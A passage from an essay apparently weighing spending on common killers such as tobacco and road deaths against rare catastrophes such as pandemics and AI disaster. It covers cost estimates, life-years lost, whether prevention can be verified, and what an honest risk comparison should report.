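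Reliable figures for current spending are scarce. Shulman and Thornley report that the Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years for biological threats, about $18 billion a year, though actual spending may differ. Mueller and Stewart's estimate of the extra spending on counterterrorism is about four times that yearly amount. For AI safety, Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants from the National Science Foundation, which excludes spending by companies and charities. The best-value measures against chronic disease would cost only $2.4 billion a year across all the poorer countries that Watkins and colleagues studied.

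The choice is less stark than it looks from these budgets, because tobacco taxes raise money. The Task Force on Fiscal Policy for Health (2024) estimates that taxes raising the price of tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks by half could bring in $3.7 trillion worldwide over five years. Building the vaccine factories would take less than 2 per cent of that. Consumers bear the cost, but a government can use the same tax to reduce a common killer and pay for pandemic preparation.

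### Counting years of life

Tobacco mostly kills older people, while a catastrophe might kill people of every age. *Global health 2050* reports that smokers who start young and never quit lose at least 10 to 13 years of life on average. That average includes smokers whom tobacco doesn't kill, so those it does kill lose more. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids estimates that raising prices by half would prevent 27 million early deaths and save 536 million years of life over 50 years, or about 20 years per death. By comparison, Americans of all ages have about 44 years left on average, by Shulman and Thornley's figures.

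If each victim in the equal-budget example loses 20 years of life to the common killer or 44 to the catastrophe, the advantage of spending on the catastrophe grows from 2 to 1 in lives to more than 4 to 1 in years. If the catastrophe is ten times less likely, spending on the common killer is still better, but by a little over 2 to 1 in years instead of 5 to 1 in lives.

If we count years of life lost instead of deaths, extinction would match tobacco's expected toll at a yearly probability of about 0.04 per cent, down from 0.09 per cent. Pandemics also move closer to tobacco. If their victims were as young as the general population, 2.5 million expected deaths a year would mean the loss of about 110 million years of life, three-quarters of tobacco's total. If most victims were old, as with COVID-19, the gap would be much wider.

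But counting life-years can also make catastrophe prevention look like worse value for money. Shulman and Thornley find that if a healthy year is valued at $100,000, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American medical researchers often cite but Shulman and Thornley consider out of date, the package would cost more than it is worth. Some people reject counting life-years altogether because it gives less weight to saving the old.

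### Can anyone tell whether prevention works?

The best reason to favour common killers is that people can find out whether their money is saving lives. The Philippines could judge its tobacco tax by two years of sales figures. But suppose someone claims that a programme has cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Even about 3,000 years without a catastrophe would be only 20 times as likely if the claim were true as if the programme had achieved nothing.

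Without that feedback, a useless programme can run for decades while its staff sincerely believe that it works. The problem is worse when officials choose among many such programmes, because if they pick the one with the highest estimated benefit, they will tend to pick one whose benefit is overestimated.

Refusing to fund anything whose benefit can't be measured treats that benefit as zero. Such a rule would have ruled out preparing to trace Ebola contacts in Nigeria before the virus arrived. Officials can also measure intermediate steps, such as how quickly factories switch to a new vaccine or how soon laboratories detect a pathogen, and they can see whether the system works in smaller outbreaks. Tobacco control relies on similar reasoning, since the fall in sales is measured but most of the lives saved are calculated.

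This reply is convincing for pandemics, because doctors know that earlier vaccination saves lives. It is much weaker for AI, because researchers can measure whether a safety method makes a model deceive people less often, but nobody has shown how much reducing deception changes the chance of extinction.

A sensible compromise is to require a wider margin where the evidence is weaker. The vaccine factories would pay for themselves even if pandemics were ten times rarer than Glennerster and colleagues assume. The catastrophe package would fail if its effect were a tenth of the cautious 0.1 points, but it would pass at a tenth of 0.5 points if the other assumptions were the ones Shulman and Thornley prefer.

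### What an honest comparison should report

Anyone who compares a common killer with a rare catastrophe should report:

- the period covered, and why it starts and ends where it does
- the share of deaths that the largest event causes
- an exceedance curve, or at least the chances of a few different tolls
- whether each danger is growing or shrinking
- the uncertainty in each estimate
- how much it would cost to reduce each risk, and by how much

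Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, about 10 times the risk of dying in a car accident.

| What to report | What Shulman and Thornley give |
|---|---|
| Period | The next ten years for catastrophes, the past ten for road deaths |
| Largest event's share | Not stated, but practically all, since they count only events that kill at least 5 billion |
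| Exceedance curve | The chance of one size of event, plus a few separate forecasts for smaller ones |
| Trend | A constant risk per decade, with reasons to doubt it in a footnote |
| Uncertainty | Several published estimates for each danger, but no range for the 1 per cent |
| Cost of reducing each risk | $400 billion for catastrophes, nothing for cars |

The missing range affects the ranking most. With the 41,000 road deaths a year that Shulman and Thornley cite, the ratio is closer to 8 than to 10. If the calculation instead used the superforecasters' estimates for AI and engineered pathogens, and assumed that a nuclear war would not kill billions, the catastrophes would carry less than half the risk of driving. However, the superforecasters' figures cover only extinction.

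Even if the ratio of 10 were exactly right, it wouldn't show that the next dollar should go to preventing catastrophes. We would also need to know how much that dollar could reduce road deaths, and Shulman and Thornley give no cost for preventing a car death.
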